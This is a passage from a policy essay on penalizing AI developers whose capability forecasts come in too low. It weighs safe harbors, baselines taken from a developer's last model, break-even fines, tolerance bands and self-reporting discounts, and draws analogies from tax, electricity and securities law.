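- **Outside review.** A reviewer appointed by the regulator checks the work and sees every outside estimate that the developer commissioned.
- **Records.** It keeps its code, results and internal estimates. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a precedent, a requirement that developers keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years.
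- **Correction.** It tells the regulator within days if evidence during or after training suggests that the model will exceed the range. The securities shelter creates no duty to update a forecast, but an AI developer that reports early can still limit the danger.

The developer would also lose protection if the people who approved the forecast expected a more capable model than the one it described. To stop them from avoiding the question, the law could require several named researchers to record their own estimates before the developer files the forecast.

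The required precautions should depend on the top of the forecast's 90% range. Suppose the method's past errors have a standard deviation of 10 tasks. A forecast of 40 then has a range of about 24 to 56. Since the top is above the threshold of 50, the developer has to build the hardened data center. To avoid that, it would need a forecast of 33 or lower, which would leave just under a 5% chance of reaching the threshold. If better experiments cut the standard deviation to 6, the top of the range for a forecast of 40 would be just below 50, and the developer could save $50 million by not building the data center.

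### Who approves the methods?

The regulator should approve methods on the advice of independent specialists. Developers could propose methods but shouldn't vote on them. In Kolt and colleagues' reporting scheme, outside experts similarly advise governments on what developers should report. The specialists could test a proposed method by using it to predict existing large models' scores from the small training runs behind them, without looking at those scores, and then comparing the predictions with the actual scores.

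A forecasting method can become outdated within months. Under SB 53, California's technology department reviews the law's main definitions once a year and recommends changes to the legislature, which would be too slow here. The regulator could instead let each approval expire after six months unless recent results support renewal. It could also suspend a method if three of the last ten models exceeded the top of their forecast ranges. With accurate 90% ranges and independent errors, that would happen about 1% of the time. A new post-training technique could push several models above their ranges at once, but the method would need revising then too. Changes should apply only to later filings.

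An allowance for unlisted methods, like the one in tax law, would help between reviews. A developer that discovered a better technique could raise its forecast above the approved method's result without asking the specialists, but it would need their agreement to go below that result.

When a method is widely used, the whole industry can also be wrong at once, as happened when rating agencies assumed that house prices wouldn't fall nationwide. The regulator could reduce this risk by approving at least two methods that rely on different data and requiring developers to use the higher result. To help developers improve the methods, the regulator could pool their forecasting errors and share the statistics with those that contribute. This would extend Kolt and colleagues' principle of sharing safety information only with developers that provide it.

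For some abilities, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, there would be no forecasting method to approve. The safe harbor shouldn't cover forecasts of those abilities until someone shows that a method works.

### What a safe harbor costs

Without a safe harbor, honest developers are sometimes penalized for bad luck. If twenty developers each file an honest forecast with a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, one will cross on average. Suppose it owes a $200 million charge on top of the $50 million for late precautions. A large company could accept that risk, but a cautious one might declare a higher figure than it believes and spend $50 million on protection it doesn't need. If many companies do this, the regulator can't easily tell which models are dangerous. Where filing is voluntary, a developer may also choose not to file a forecast.

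Omnicare made a similar argument about silence. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that companies have strong economic reasons to talk about what they sell. A developer that needs a forecast to win an exemption also has a strong reason to file one. Developers are more likely to stay silent under a law that calls for forecasts but gives them no benefit for filing.

The main objection to a safe harbor is that it weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose a developer privately believes the chance of crossing is 40%, but the approved method puts it at 4%. If testers find every crossing, skipping precautions costs the developer an average of $100 million with the charge and $20 million if the safe harbor removes it. Precautions cost $50 million in advance, so under the safe harbor the developer saves money by following a method it doesn't believe. The honesty condition forbids this, but the regulator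 would have to prove what the developer believed. Staff may also focus on producing a file that satisfies a reviewer instead of finding out what the model will do. If the model crosses, no one is charged for the risk the public bore.

Whether to offer a safe harbor despite this drawback depends on why forecasts fail. If most errors come from discoveries nobody could have anticipated, fines won't improve forecasts much, so excusing those errors does little harm. If most come from neglect that a reviewer can't see, fining every miss is better, because it gives developers a reason to investigate more thoroughly without anyone having to prove the neglect. A narrow safe harbor seems justified for forecasts of broad test scores, because a reviewer can check the experiments and the forecasting method has a track record.

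### Excusing the fine but not the duties

A fine punishes a developer for how it made its forecast. The duty to protect the weights exists because of what the model can do, and a thief gets the same model whether the developer was careless or unlucky. If the model solves 58 tasks, the developer should have to build the hardened data center even if it met every condition of the safe harbor.

Tax law already separates the penalty from the underlying obligation, since a company with perfect documents avoids the penalty but still owes the tax and interest. The air-pollution rules also require a permit if an overhaul actually causes a significant increase in emissions, whatever the utility projected. The good-faith clause in California's SB 1047 would also have spared a developer the penalty without excusing its missing safeguards.

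EES Coke, a DTE subsidiary, told Michigan's regulator in 2014 that a proposed change was not a major modification, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Parent Companies Providing Management Services to Subsidiary Held Liable as Facility Operator*. The Justice Department's *Court Orders EES Coke Battery to Comply with Clean Air Act* reports that a court recently set a $100 million penalty and ordered the defendants to seek the required permits. Had EES Coke qualified for a safe harbor like the one proposed here, it would have avoided the penalty but still needed the permits.

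Even if an AI law excuses a developer that skipped precautions in good faith, it could require the developer to pay for extra monitoring to find out whether anyone copied the weights while they were poorly protected, and to keep the model offline until the data center is secure enough. Neither step would recover stolen weights, so where a single theft would be catastrophic, the law should require the precautions before training, whatever the developer forecasts.

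## Can a developer's last model stand in for a forecast?

A law could avoid judging forecasts by basing a developer's precautions on its last model. A developer that prepared for a model somewhat more capable than its last one would be safe from fines, however capable the new model turned out to be. American income tax has a rule like this, and it costs almost nothing to administer. For AI, it is hard to choose how large an improvement developers should prepare for, because leading developers have often improved on their last model by more than a modest margin.

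### Paying tax on income nobody knows yet

Americans owe income tax during the year they earn the money. People without an employer to withhold it pay in four installments, the first due in April, long before they know what they will earn. Anyone who pays too little owes a charge that works like interest on the shortfall. Under govinfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code § 6654*, people avoid this charge if their installments add up to 90% of this year's tax or 100% of last year's, whichever is less. For people whose income exceeded $150,000 last year, the 100% becomes 110%.

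Suppose a consultant earned $100,000 last year and owed $20,000 in tax. This year her income triples and she owes $70,000. If she pays four installments of $5,000, she owes the other $50,000 the following April, but she is not charged for underpaying during the year. If she couldn't base her installments on last year's tax, she would have had to pay $63,000 during the year. Paying only $20,000 would then have cost her about $2,000 at an interest rate of 7%.

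The rule is easy to administer because officials need only last year's tax return and the dates of her payments. They don't ask what she expected to earn, and she would be protected even if she had signed the contract that tripled her income back in January. They also don't usually judge the excuses of people who pay too little, since the regulation, as quoted by FindLaw, applies the charge "whether or not there was reasonable cause". The main exceptions are for disasters and similar events, and for people who have recently retired or become disabled.

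Congress seems to have simplified the rule on using last year's tax. The limits on its use once depended partly on the current year's income, but Congress replaced them in 1993, according to legislative notes reprinted by CustomsMobile. The present limits depend only on last year's income, which the taxpayer already knows.

### The same rule for a model

An AI law could protect developers from fines if they take the precautions required for their last model's measured score plus a fixed margin. An old tax regulation, the Internal Revenue Service's *§ 1.6655–2T* (2004), used a similar margin by requiring corporations that used one safe harbor to assume their income would be at least 120% of the previous year's.

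Suppose the developer's last model solved 35 of the 100 hacking tasks and the margin is 10. The developer has to prepare for a model that solves 45, which is below the threshold of 50, so it can train in an ordinary data center. If the new model solves 58, the developer pays no fine but has to harden the data center from then on. With a margin of 15, the developer would have had to build the hardened data center before training.

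This effectively applies the threshold to the developer's previous model. With a margin of 10, any developer whose last model solved 40 or more tasks has to harden its data center before training the next one. Nobody has to predict anything, and the regulator doesn't have to approve a forecasting method. By contrast, SB 1047's comparison with an existing model still required a developer to predict that its new model would be weaker.

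The rule also removes the reward for predicting low, since a prediction no longer affects what the developer has to do. The developer's researchers can write down that they expect 58 tasks without creating evidence against the company. But the company can then ignore their estimate and prepare for 45. Withdrawing the protection from fines when a developer expected a higher score would bring back the problem of proving what it believed. It would be simpler to keep that protection and let the regulator order extra precautions when it sees the researchers' estimate.

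A developer that plans a small, weak model could file a forecast instead of relying on its last model, and accept a penalty if the forecast proves too low. Similarly, a taxpayer who expects to earn less than last year can pay 90% of what she thinks she will owe instead of basing her payments on last year's tax.

The comparison with tax fails in one important way, because a margin that is too small does much more harm than a low tax installment. The government still gets the consultant's full $50,000 later, but late precautions don't undo months of exposure to theft.

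### How large would the margin have to be?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. From September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, to mid-August 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released 28 models that beat their company's previous best score. This count includes only the strongest model a company released on any one day. The table shows how many of the 28 would have exceeded the previous best by more than various margins.

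| Margin in index points | Exceeded, measured from the company's best model just before the release | Exceeded, measured from its best model six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 5 | 7 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| 8 | 1 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| 10 | 0 of 28 | 12 of 28 |
| 12 | 0 of 28 | 4 of 28 |

A margin of 8 points over the developer's previous model would have been enough for every model except Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained 8.4. But a developer has to choose its precautions before pre-training, so its baseline model may be six months old or more by the time it releases the new one. With that delay, even a margin of 10 would have been too small for 12 of the 28 models. A margin of 12 would have covered most of them, but the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, so that margin equals about ten months of progress.

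Some precautions take more than six months to set up. OpenAI's best score rose by 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which reached 167 in September 2026. A developer that started hardening a data center a year ahead would have needed a margin larger than any in the table.

These counts are rough. The index's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best model in the data, runs from 159 to 166, so a miss of a point or two may be measurement error. Many of the 28 models were probably updates built on existing pre-trained models, and new pre-training runs may produce larger gains.

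A general index also doesn't measure any dangerous capability. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert the index into expected scores on individual benchmarks, and where a curve is steep, a small gain in general ability produces a large gain on the test. A regulator should therefore set the margin in terms of scores on the test the law uses.

Two recent results suggest that such margins would have to be large. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra. A 20-point margin would have been at least 1.5 points too small, and the full shortfall is unknown because Astra got the maximum score. A 25-point margin would have put the expected score above 100%, so in practice OpenAI would have had to take every precaution the law could require.

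The other result comes from a biology exercise that Anthropic ran with teams of researchers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the graders' estimate that the work teams did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A margin of 50% above the Opus 5.5 figure would have covered only 12.6 days. These estimates are a weak basis for a legal margin because they are graders' judgments about a small exercise.

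### Why large corporations can't use last year's tax

The tax rule's exception for large corporations matters more for AI than the rule itself. Most corporations can avoid the charge by paying 100% of last year's tax, but govinfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code § 6655* generally requires large ones to pay 100% of this year's. A corporation is large if its taxable income reached $1 million in any of the previous three years. A large corporation can use last year's figure only for its first installment, and has to make up any shortfall in the next one.

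The statute doesn't give a reason, but there are two likely ones. If large corporations could defer tax on a big rise in profits, the government would in effect be giving them large interest-free loans. They also have accountants who can track their income. For example, a corporation can base its third installment on its first six months' income, scaled up to a full year, so it doesn't have to guess the whole year's income in April.

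The leading AI developers are in a similar position. They have the staff and data to make a forecast, and the public has the most to lose if their precautions are inadequate. A law could limit the last-model rule to developers whose best model is far below the threshold, say one that solves fewer than 25 hacking tasks. Other developers would have to file a forecast or take the precautions. They could update the forecast using tests run during training, much as corporations update their installments, but by then it would be too late to build a data center.

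The tax exception depends on a company's size, not its growth. A company whose income rises from $200,000 to $900,000 can still use last year's tax, while a large corporation with falling profits can't rely on it for the whole year. An AI regulator also has to worry about developers that start far behind and catch up in one step. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's best model scored 133 in April 2025, and its next major model, Muse Spark, scored almost 153 a year later. That gain is more than twice the largest one-step gain by any of the three leaders in the table. If a small developer raises billions of dollars or buys far more chips than it used for its last model, it should lose the right to use the rule before it trains the next one.

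### Weak predecessors and first models

A developer could try to lower its baseline by releasing a weak model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored about 144 on the index, twelve days after GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 162. If "last model" meant the latest release, OpenAI's baseline would have fallen by about 18 points, though there is no reason to think it released Instant to influence any rule. The law should use the best model the developer has trained in the past three years, counting models it has kept for internal use.

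Tax law also stops a corporation from avoiding "large" status by moving its business into a new company or splitting up. Under govinfo's *§ 1.6655–4 Large corporations* (2012), a corporation can count as large because of the income of a predecessor whose business it took over, and affiliated companies must share the $1 million allowance. An AI law would need the same protection against a developer that moves its researchers and chips into a new company with no previous models.

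Under-elicitation is harder to stop. Every task that testers miss lowers the baseline for the next model, so the regulator would need independent testers for the old model as well as the new one.

A first-time developer has no baseline. Under the tax code, an individual who owed no tax last year generally faces no charge for underpaying this year, whatever they earn. Corporations once had a similar advantage. Tax Notes describes a 1986 case in which Berkshire Hathaway avoided the charge because a court found that it had paid no tax of the relevant kind the year before. Today a corporation can use last year's figure only if its return showed some tax due.

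An AI law should follow the corporate rule here, because a newcomer's first model can be very capable. Thinking Machines' first models in Epoch's data appeared in July 2026, and the better one scored 150, about the same as OpenAI's best model eleven months earlier. A newcomer could use a figure based on the best models in the industry, or file a forecast.

### A rival's model or a multiple of compute

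Using the industry's best model as everyone's baseline would make the baseline harder to game and account for more of the large jumps. A 10-point margin above the best model any company had released six months earlier would have been too small for 6 of the 28 models, instead of 12. The change would make little difference to the leading developers when their models have similar scores. For example, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

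An industry baseline would affect smaller companies a great deal. In April 2026 the French developer Mistral released a model that scored 143, when the industry's best was 162. With a 10-point margin added to the industry's best, Mistral would have had to prepare its next model for a score of 172. An industry baseline therefore suits newcomers with large budgets and companies near the frontier better than companies that have stayed well behind it.

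A compute multiple would be easier to check. A developer could keep the precautions it used for its last model as long as the new one used no more than, say, twice the training compute. But this rule would miss gains from better data or post-training, which account for many of the cases the margin is meant to catch.

According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested perplexity as another yardstick for progress and has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so a margin in perplexity would produce fewer surprises than one in test scores. But a base model has only been through pre-training, so the margin would miss whatever post-training adds.

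### When to change the margin

A margin based on past gains can become outdated in a single release. OpenAI's best score on the index rose by less than 3 points from March 2023 to August 2024. A regulator looking at that record might have thought a margin of 3 points generous. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models, which beat the company's previous best by 7.6 points. Epoch AI estimates that around April 2024, progress at the frontier sped up from about 8 points a year to 15.

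The regulator could recalculate the margin every six months from the gains of the previous two years, and apply the new figure only to models that developers haven't started training. If progress slowed, the margin would shrink and developers would spend less on precautions they didn't need.

The regulator would also have to recalculate the margin whenever the test changed. On 3 September 2026, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a finding by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on its index. Within about a week, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead on a revised version. Astra would have exceeded a 5-point margin on the new version but not on the old one. Globaia, which charts the data from Epoch's index, explains that Epoch recalculates every score as it adds models and benchmarks, so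 older scores can shift by a few points. The regulator should therefore rerun the old models on the new test before it sets a new margin.

Frequent updates would not have helped with o1-mini, because no earlier release had shown how much reasoning training could add. To cover a jump like that, the regulator would have to set a margin well above anything on record, and many developers would then pay for precautions their next model didn't need.

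## How large should the penalty be, and should it grow with the miss?

A fine for a low forecast should at least cancel what the developer expected to gain by filing it. In the hacking example, the minimum fine is $200 million if testers find every model that crosses the threshold, and more than twice that if they find only half. Most of the fine should depend on whether the model crossed a threshold that the developer said it wouldn't, because that kind of miss leaves a dangerous model badly guarded. A smaller charge can grow with the size of the miss, to discourage developers from making every forecast slightly too low.

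### The break-even fine

A developer that files low skips precautions that cost C. With probability p, its model crosses the threshold anyway, and with probability d, testers find out. The developer then has to pay for the precautions late and pay a fine, F. Filing low therefore costs it pd(C + F) on average, while filing honestly costs it C. The two costs are equal when

F = C(1 − pd) / (pd).

For p, the regulator should use the cutoff in the law, which is 20% in the example.

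| Share of crossings that testers find | Fine if precautions cost $50 million | Fine if delay raises the cost to $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | $400 million |
| 75% | $283 million | $567 million |
| 50% | $450 million | $900 million |
| 25% | $950 million | $1.9 billion |

A regulator can set smaller fines if it finds more of the crossings. If hiring more testers and protecting employees who report hidden results raises the share it finds from 50% to 75%, it can cut the fine by more than a third.

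A developer that privately puts the chance of crossing at 40% has more reason to expect a fine for filing a low forecast than one that puts it at 21%. If testers find every crossing, a $75 million fine is enough to deter the developer at 40% from filing low. The full $200 million is needed only to deter developers with estimates barely above 20%, whose low filings do the least harm. A legislature that finds $200 million excessive could therefore choose a smaller fine and still deter the most harmful low filings.

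The largest fines that current law allows are far too small for some developers and ample for others.

| Developer's annual turnover | EU maximum | California maximum under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | $1 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | $1 million |

If we treat a euro as a dollar, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover reaches $200 million at a turnover of about $6.7 billion. Anthropic earned more than four times that in two quarters of 2026. But the AI Act doesn't penalize an overshoot as such. National regulators also couldn't add their own fines under these rules, because only the European Commission can enforce them against developers of general-purpose models.

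According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the state's limit from $10 million to address opponents' concerns. Even $10 million would have been only a twentieth of the break-even fine.

Turnover is also a poor basis for fining startups. A company with almost no sales can raise €2 billion and train a frontier model, but its maximum fine in Europe would be €15 million, less than a third of what the precautions cost. A cap based on the cost of the model would work better. Under the percentages in SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on a model, excluding labor, could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

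### What the fine costs an honest developer

A developer that honestly believes the chance of crossing is 10% is allowed to skip the precautions. With a $200 million fine, it expects to pay $25 million: $20 million in fines and $5 million for late precautions. Taking the precautions in advance would cost twice as much, so the developer still does best by filing what it believes.

Payments vary widely around the average. For each model, the developer has a 90% chance of owing nothing and a 10% chance of owing $250 million. If it trains ten such models, there is a 65% chance that at least one will cross the threshold. A safe harbor would spare the developer the fine if it had forecast carefully.

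### How large a miss to forgive

When developers forecast a score, the regulator can set a tolerance band and ignore misses within it. Suppose honest errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points. The table compares honest developers with developers that lower every forecast by 10 points, and gives the fine that would cancel a $30 million gain from lowering them.

| Band | Honest forecasts penalized | Shaded forecasts penalized | Fine that cancels the gain | Average cost to an honest developer |
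|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 11% | 50% | $76 million | $8 million |
| 16 points | 2% | 23% | $147 million | $3 million |

With the 10-point band, shading a forecast raises the developer's chance of a fine by 39 percentage points, so a $76 million fine adds about $30 million to what the developer can expect to pay. With the 16-point band, shading raises the chance by only 20 points, so the fine has to be nearly twice as large to have the same effect. Honest developers still pay less than half as much on average under the wider band, because they exceed it so rarely.

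Neither band deters a developer that needs to lower its forecast by only a few points. Suppose its honest forecast is 52 tasks, and it files 49 to avoid building the hardened data center. With the 16-point band, its chance of a fine rises from about 2% to 5%, which costs it $4 million on average. With the narrower band, the average cost is $6 million. Both amounts are far less than the $50 million cost of the building, so the law also needs the separate fine for crossing the threshold.

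### Steps, slopes and thresholds

If a fine starts at the edge of a band, a single task can decide whether the developer pays it. A developer that forecast 40, with a band of 10 points, would pay nothing for a score of 50 but $76 million for a score of 51. The developer would have good reason to hold back some post-training until after the test, or to hire lawyers to argue that one task was faulty.

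The regulator could instead charge $10 million for each point beyond the band. An overshoot of 18 points would then cost $80 million, and a disputed task would change the fine by only $10 million. A rising charge also gives developers a reason to limit the overshoot once they know they have missed. If the fine is the same for an overshoot of 11 points as for one of 30, a developer that has already reached 11 faces no further fine for going higher. Economists discuss this problem as marginal deterrence (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998, *Public Enforcement of Law*).

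Equal misses can do very different amounts of harm, however. Consider three developers that each overshoot by 10 tasks:

- One forecasts 20 and gets 30. An ordinary data center was good enough either way.
- One forecasts 45 and gets 55. It trained a dangerous model without the hardened data center.
- One forecasts 60 and gets 70. It had to build the hardened data center anyway.

Only the developer that forecast 45 should face a heavy fine. But if the whole $200 million falls due at 50 tasks, going from 49 to 50 raises the fine from nothing to $200 million. The fine could instead be $20 million for each task from 46 to 55, reaching $100 million at 50 and the full $200 million at 55. For a developer with a 20% chance of reaching 50 and a standard deviation of 10 tasks, the expected fine stays close to $40 million, so it has about the same reason to be honest.

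The drawback is that a developer whose model solves 48 tasks would owe $60 million even though the model had not crossed the threshold. That is defensible if the test is noisy, since the same model might solve 51 on another day, but it would be harder to defend if the test gave nearly the same result every time.

### Penalty scales in other fields

Regulators already use graduated penalties for errors in electricity schedules, property values and profit forecasts. The last column shows the result of applying the same percentages to an AI developer that forecast 40 and got 58.

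| What people declare | No surcharge or penalty | Middle band | Top band | Forecast of 40, result of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity they will use or deliver (US) | Off by up to 1.5% | 1.5% to 7.5%: 10% worse price | Over 7.5%: 25% worse price | Top band |
| Value of property in an estate (US) | Over 65% of the true value | 40% to 65%: 20% of the unpaid tax | 40% or less: 40% of the unpaid tax | No penalty |
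| Profits of a newly listed company (China, 1996) | Less than 10% too high | 10% to 20%: public apology | Over 20%: penalties if fraudulent | Top band |

The electricity scale comes from the *Open Access Transmission Tariff* (2020), a model contract written by FERC, America's federal energy regulator. Customers schedule how much power they will use or deliver each hour. Suppose replacement power costs $40 per megawatt-hour. A customer that uses more than it scheduled pays $40, $44 or $50 for the extra power, depending on which of three size bands the error falls in. One that uses less receives $40, $36 or $30 for the surplus. Errors in the smallest band are netted over the month, so honest mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out while a consistent bias adds up.

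Wind farms and other generators that can't control their output pay the middle rate even when their misses fall in the top band. An AI law could similarly set lower penalties for misses on abilities that nobody can forecast well. But other power plants can cover the shortfall when the wind drops, and there is no similar remedy when a model is stolen.

These charges work partly because customers can correct their schedules. FERC (2020) found that the charges for generators could be unjust if customers could not adjust their schedules within the hour, so it required grid operators to accept changes every 15 minutes. An AI developer that raises its forecast during training can at least pause before the model becomes more dangerous, so the law should give it some credit for correcting the forecast.

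Percentage penalties can also fail when the amount they multiply is negative or very small. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PSCo Tariff Revisions Regarding Energy Generator Imbalance Penalty Charges* (2016) describes how tax credits for wind power can push the cost of energy below zero. A customer that would normally receive $20 for taking an extra megawatt-hour then receives $25 at a price of 125%, so the customer with the largest error gets the best deal. Similarly, a fine based on turnover would be close to zero for a startup with almost no turnover.

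The electricity surcharges can be small because a customer files thousands of hourly schedules a year, and the charges for a consistent bias add up. The penalty for each miss needs to be much larger for a developer that trains one flagship model a year.

### Undervalued estates

The estate scale is in Section 6662 of the American tax code, which also contains the transfer-pricing penalties. Suppose an estate includes a property worth $10 million and the tax rate is 40%. If the estate values the property at $6.6 million, it underpays by $1.36 million. If the IRS notices, the estate owes that amount plus interest, but no valuation penalty. If it declares $6.5 million instead, it underpays by $1.4 million and, if the IRS notices, also owes a penalty of $280,000.

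The penalty rate jumps from one band to the next, and within a band the penalty grows with the unpaid tax. But a 20% penalty is a weak deterrent. Ignoring interest, an estate can expect to lose by understating only if the IRS catches more than five out of six such cases.

The band is also too generous for AI. Appraisers often disagree about what a property is worth, but a regulator that allowed capability forecasts to be 35% too low would excuse a developer that forecast 40 and got 58.

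### China's public apologies

The Chinese scale provides the best evidence on whether penalties change forecasts. Companies selling shares for the first time had a reason to forecast high profits, because a high forecast could raise the share price. From December 1996, if a company's forecast was 10% to 20% too high, the company and its auditor both had to explain the error and apologize in a newspaper chosen by the regulator. The regulator penalized larger misses if it judged them fraudulent. In 1997 it publicly denounced eight companies. One had forecast a profit of 50 million yuan but earned 12 million. Its forecast assumed a gross profit rate of 80%, although its recent average was 20%.

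*The Impact of the CSRC Regulation No. 12-1996* (Mon and Liu, 2009) compared 313 profit forecasts made before the rule with 545 made after it. On average, profits fell short of forecasts by 1.6% before the rule and exceeded them by 1.6% after it. The average size of the error, regardless of direction, fell from 16.7% to 14.5%, but the statistical evidence for this improvement was weaker.

The comparison between 1996 and 1997 shows a similar pattern. Forecasts became clearly less optimistic, but the improvement in accuracy was significant only after Mon and Liu adjusted for the change in bias. They suggest that companies may have become too conservative. Penalties might likewise raise AI developers' capability forecasts more than they improve their accuracy. That would still be progress for safety, since the main worry is forecasts that are too low.

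The penalties may not have deterred overoptimistic forecasts on their own, because the same regulation stopped companies from using profit forecasts to set their share price, which removed much of the reward for exaggerating. Kao, Wu and Yang (2009), in *Regulations, earnings management, and post-IPO performance*, also concluded that penalties deterred overoptimistic forecasts. But they found some evidence that rules tying share prices to reported profits led companies to inflate those profits. A law that ties expensive duties to an AI system's test score gives developers a similar reason to manipulate the test.

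In March 2001 China made profit forecasts optional but kept the penalties. Only 54 companies in Mon and Liu's sample published a forecast from then until the end of 2005, compared with 134 in the 15 months before the change. This suggests that penalties work best when the law requires developers to file a forecast or rewards them for filing one.

### Suing the traffic forecasters

Instead of setting a fine in advance, a law could let people who lose money sue the forecaster. Australian investors sued the engineering company AECOM after the Clem7 toll tunnel opened in Brisbane in 2010. AECOM had forecast about 100,000 vehicles a day, but the average in the first six months of tolls was 24,000, according to The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012). The tunnel cost A$3 billion to build, and its owner went bankrupt.

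The investors' main argument was that AECOM had no reasonable grounds for its forecasts. AECOM's full report included a more conservative forecast for banks, but the summary that investors saw left it out (Federal Court of Australia, *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)*, 2016). The case settled for A$121 million without admission of liability. A year earlier, AECOM had paid A$280 million to settle with the tunnel's creditors (InfraPPP World, *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*). Newspapers had put AECOM's fee for the forecasts at A$1.5 million, and AECOM reportedly believed that its liability could not exceed A$500,000 (both figures relayed in Road Pricing, *AECOM faces lawsuit over Clem7 traffic*, 2011).

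One advantage of damages is that the payment depends on what people lost, so nobody has to calculate a break-even fine. Damages also give victims' lawyers a strong reason to search for internal documents that a busy regulator might overlook.

But the process was slow and expensive. Investors received the forecast in 2006 and a settlement in 2016, after about four years of litigation, six mediations and A$19.2 million in legal costs. The company that funded the lawsuit expected about A$40 million in revenue from it, according to FIIG's *IMF announces major win on Rivercity class action* (2016). The 696 investors probably kept between half and two-thirds of the settlement, depending on how much that revenue figure overlaps with the legal costs.

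Damages would work even less well for AI forecasts. The toll-road investors knew that they had lost money and how much. If someone steals a model and uses it in a cyberattack two years later, the victims may never learn where the attackers got it. If nobody steals it, there is no loss to sue over, although the developer took the same risk. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the developer owns.

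Lawsuits can also make companies stop forecasting. AECOM stopped forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads after the first settlement. Arup faced a similar claim that it had overestimated traffic on a Brisbane toll road by a factor of four (Global Construction Review's *Arup $1.6bn lawsuit over traffic forecasts Brisbane*). It settled too, but ENR's *Arup Settles $1.7B Australia Toll Road Revenue Forecast Suit* reports that it was believed to still offer traffic forecasts. As with the rating agencies, outside forecasters are more likely to stop than AI developers are.

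### If the developer can't pay

By the time of the settlement, the two RiverCity companies that had issued and prepared the tunnel's investment offer were in liquidation, which left AECOM as the defendant with money to pay. An AI regulator could likewise be unable to collect a penalty from a startup that trains one dangerous model and then collapses.

Requiring a deposit or insurance before training would prevent this. If the company's cost of capital is 8% a year, tying up $200 million for a year costs it $16 million, which is significant for a startup but much less than the $50 million of precautions it hopes to avoid.

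### Pauses, supervision and lost privileges

A developer that files low may care more about time than money, so the regulator could penalize it with a delay. The break-even formula also works in months. If the precautions take six months and the developer has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, a crossing would have to delay it by 30 months for the expected delay to equal six. Building the data center would take six of those months, so the penalty itself would be a two-year pause. Few regulators would impose that for one wrong forecast, and few startups would survive it. Pauses are therefore more useful for protecting a dangerous model until its data center is ready than for deterring low forecasts.

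A regulator could also take away a developer's right to rely on its own forecasts. For its next three flagship models, the developer would have to accept the regulator's estimate or take the precautions regardless. This could cost up to $150 million if none of the models needed the precautions. But the penalty is weakest for leading developers, the companies that matter most. If all three of a leading developer's models will cross the threshold, it loses nothing, because it has to take the precautions anyway.

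Closer supervision is a reasonable response to a single miss that did no harm. With a 10-point band, developers that shade their forecasts by 10 points miss about five times as often as honest ones, so one miss justifies more scrutiny but isn't enough to establish dishonesty. If the errors are independent, developers that shade are 22 times as likely to miss twice in a row. The regulator could respond to a first miss by requiring extra tests during training and a second estimate for the next model, and keep larger charges for a second miss. It should still fine a developer the first time it crosses the threshold, because otherwise every developer could train one dangerous model without precautions and not be fined.

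### How a larger fine can backfire

Heavy fines encourage developers to hide results. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of building a model that crosses a capability threshold, and the fine for crossing it after filing a low forecast is $200 million. If testers find every crossing, a developer that files low expects to pay $40 million in fines. The legislature then raises the fine to $300 million, and developers respond by hiding their strongest versions more carefully. If testers now find only 60% of crossings, the expected fine falls to $36 million, so the larger fine has made filing low more attractive.

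The law should impose a separate penalty for hiding a wrong forecast, and it should be more severe than the penalty for making one. Otherwise a developer whose model has already exceeded its forecast risks little more by hiding the result.

Fines can also produce forecasts that are uselessly high. Once a developer owns a hardened data center, it can forecast that every model will solve 90 tasks, at no cost and with little risk that a model will exceed the forecast. The regulator then learns nothing from the developer's filings. Electricity customers can't do this, because they pay for errors in both directions. An AI regulator could add a small charge when a model falls far short of its forecast.

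### A discount for reporting first

A developer often learns that its model has crossed a threshold before anyone else does. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a law can get offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. The penalty for those who report has to be slightly lower than what they would expect to pay if they kept quiet.

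Suppose testers find half of all crossings and the fine is $450 million. A developer that hides a crossing has a 50% chance of paying $500 million, which is the fine plus $50 million for late precautions, so it expects to pay $250 million. If it reports the crossing, it pays a reduced fine plus the same $50 million for precautions. Reporting is therefore cheaper whenever the reduced fine is below $200 million. With a reduced fine of $190 million, reporting costs $240 million. The law still deters low filings by every developer that puts its chance of crossing above about 21%, compared with 20% without the reduced fine.

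The main benefit of a discount for self-reporting is that the regulator learns about nearly all the dangerous models instead of half of them, and can get them protected sooner. But the discount has to be limited. If the law waived the fine completely, a developer could save time by filing a low forecast, reporting later that its model had crossed the threshold, and paying only for the precautions it should have taken in the first place.

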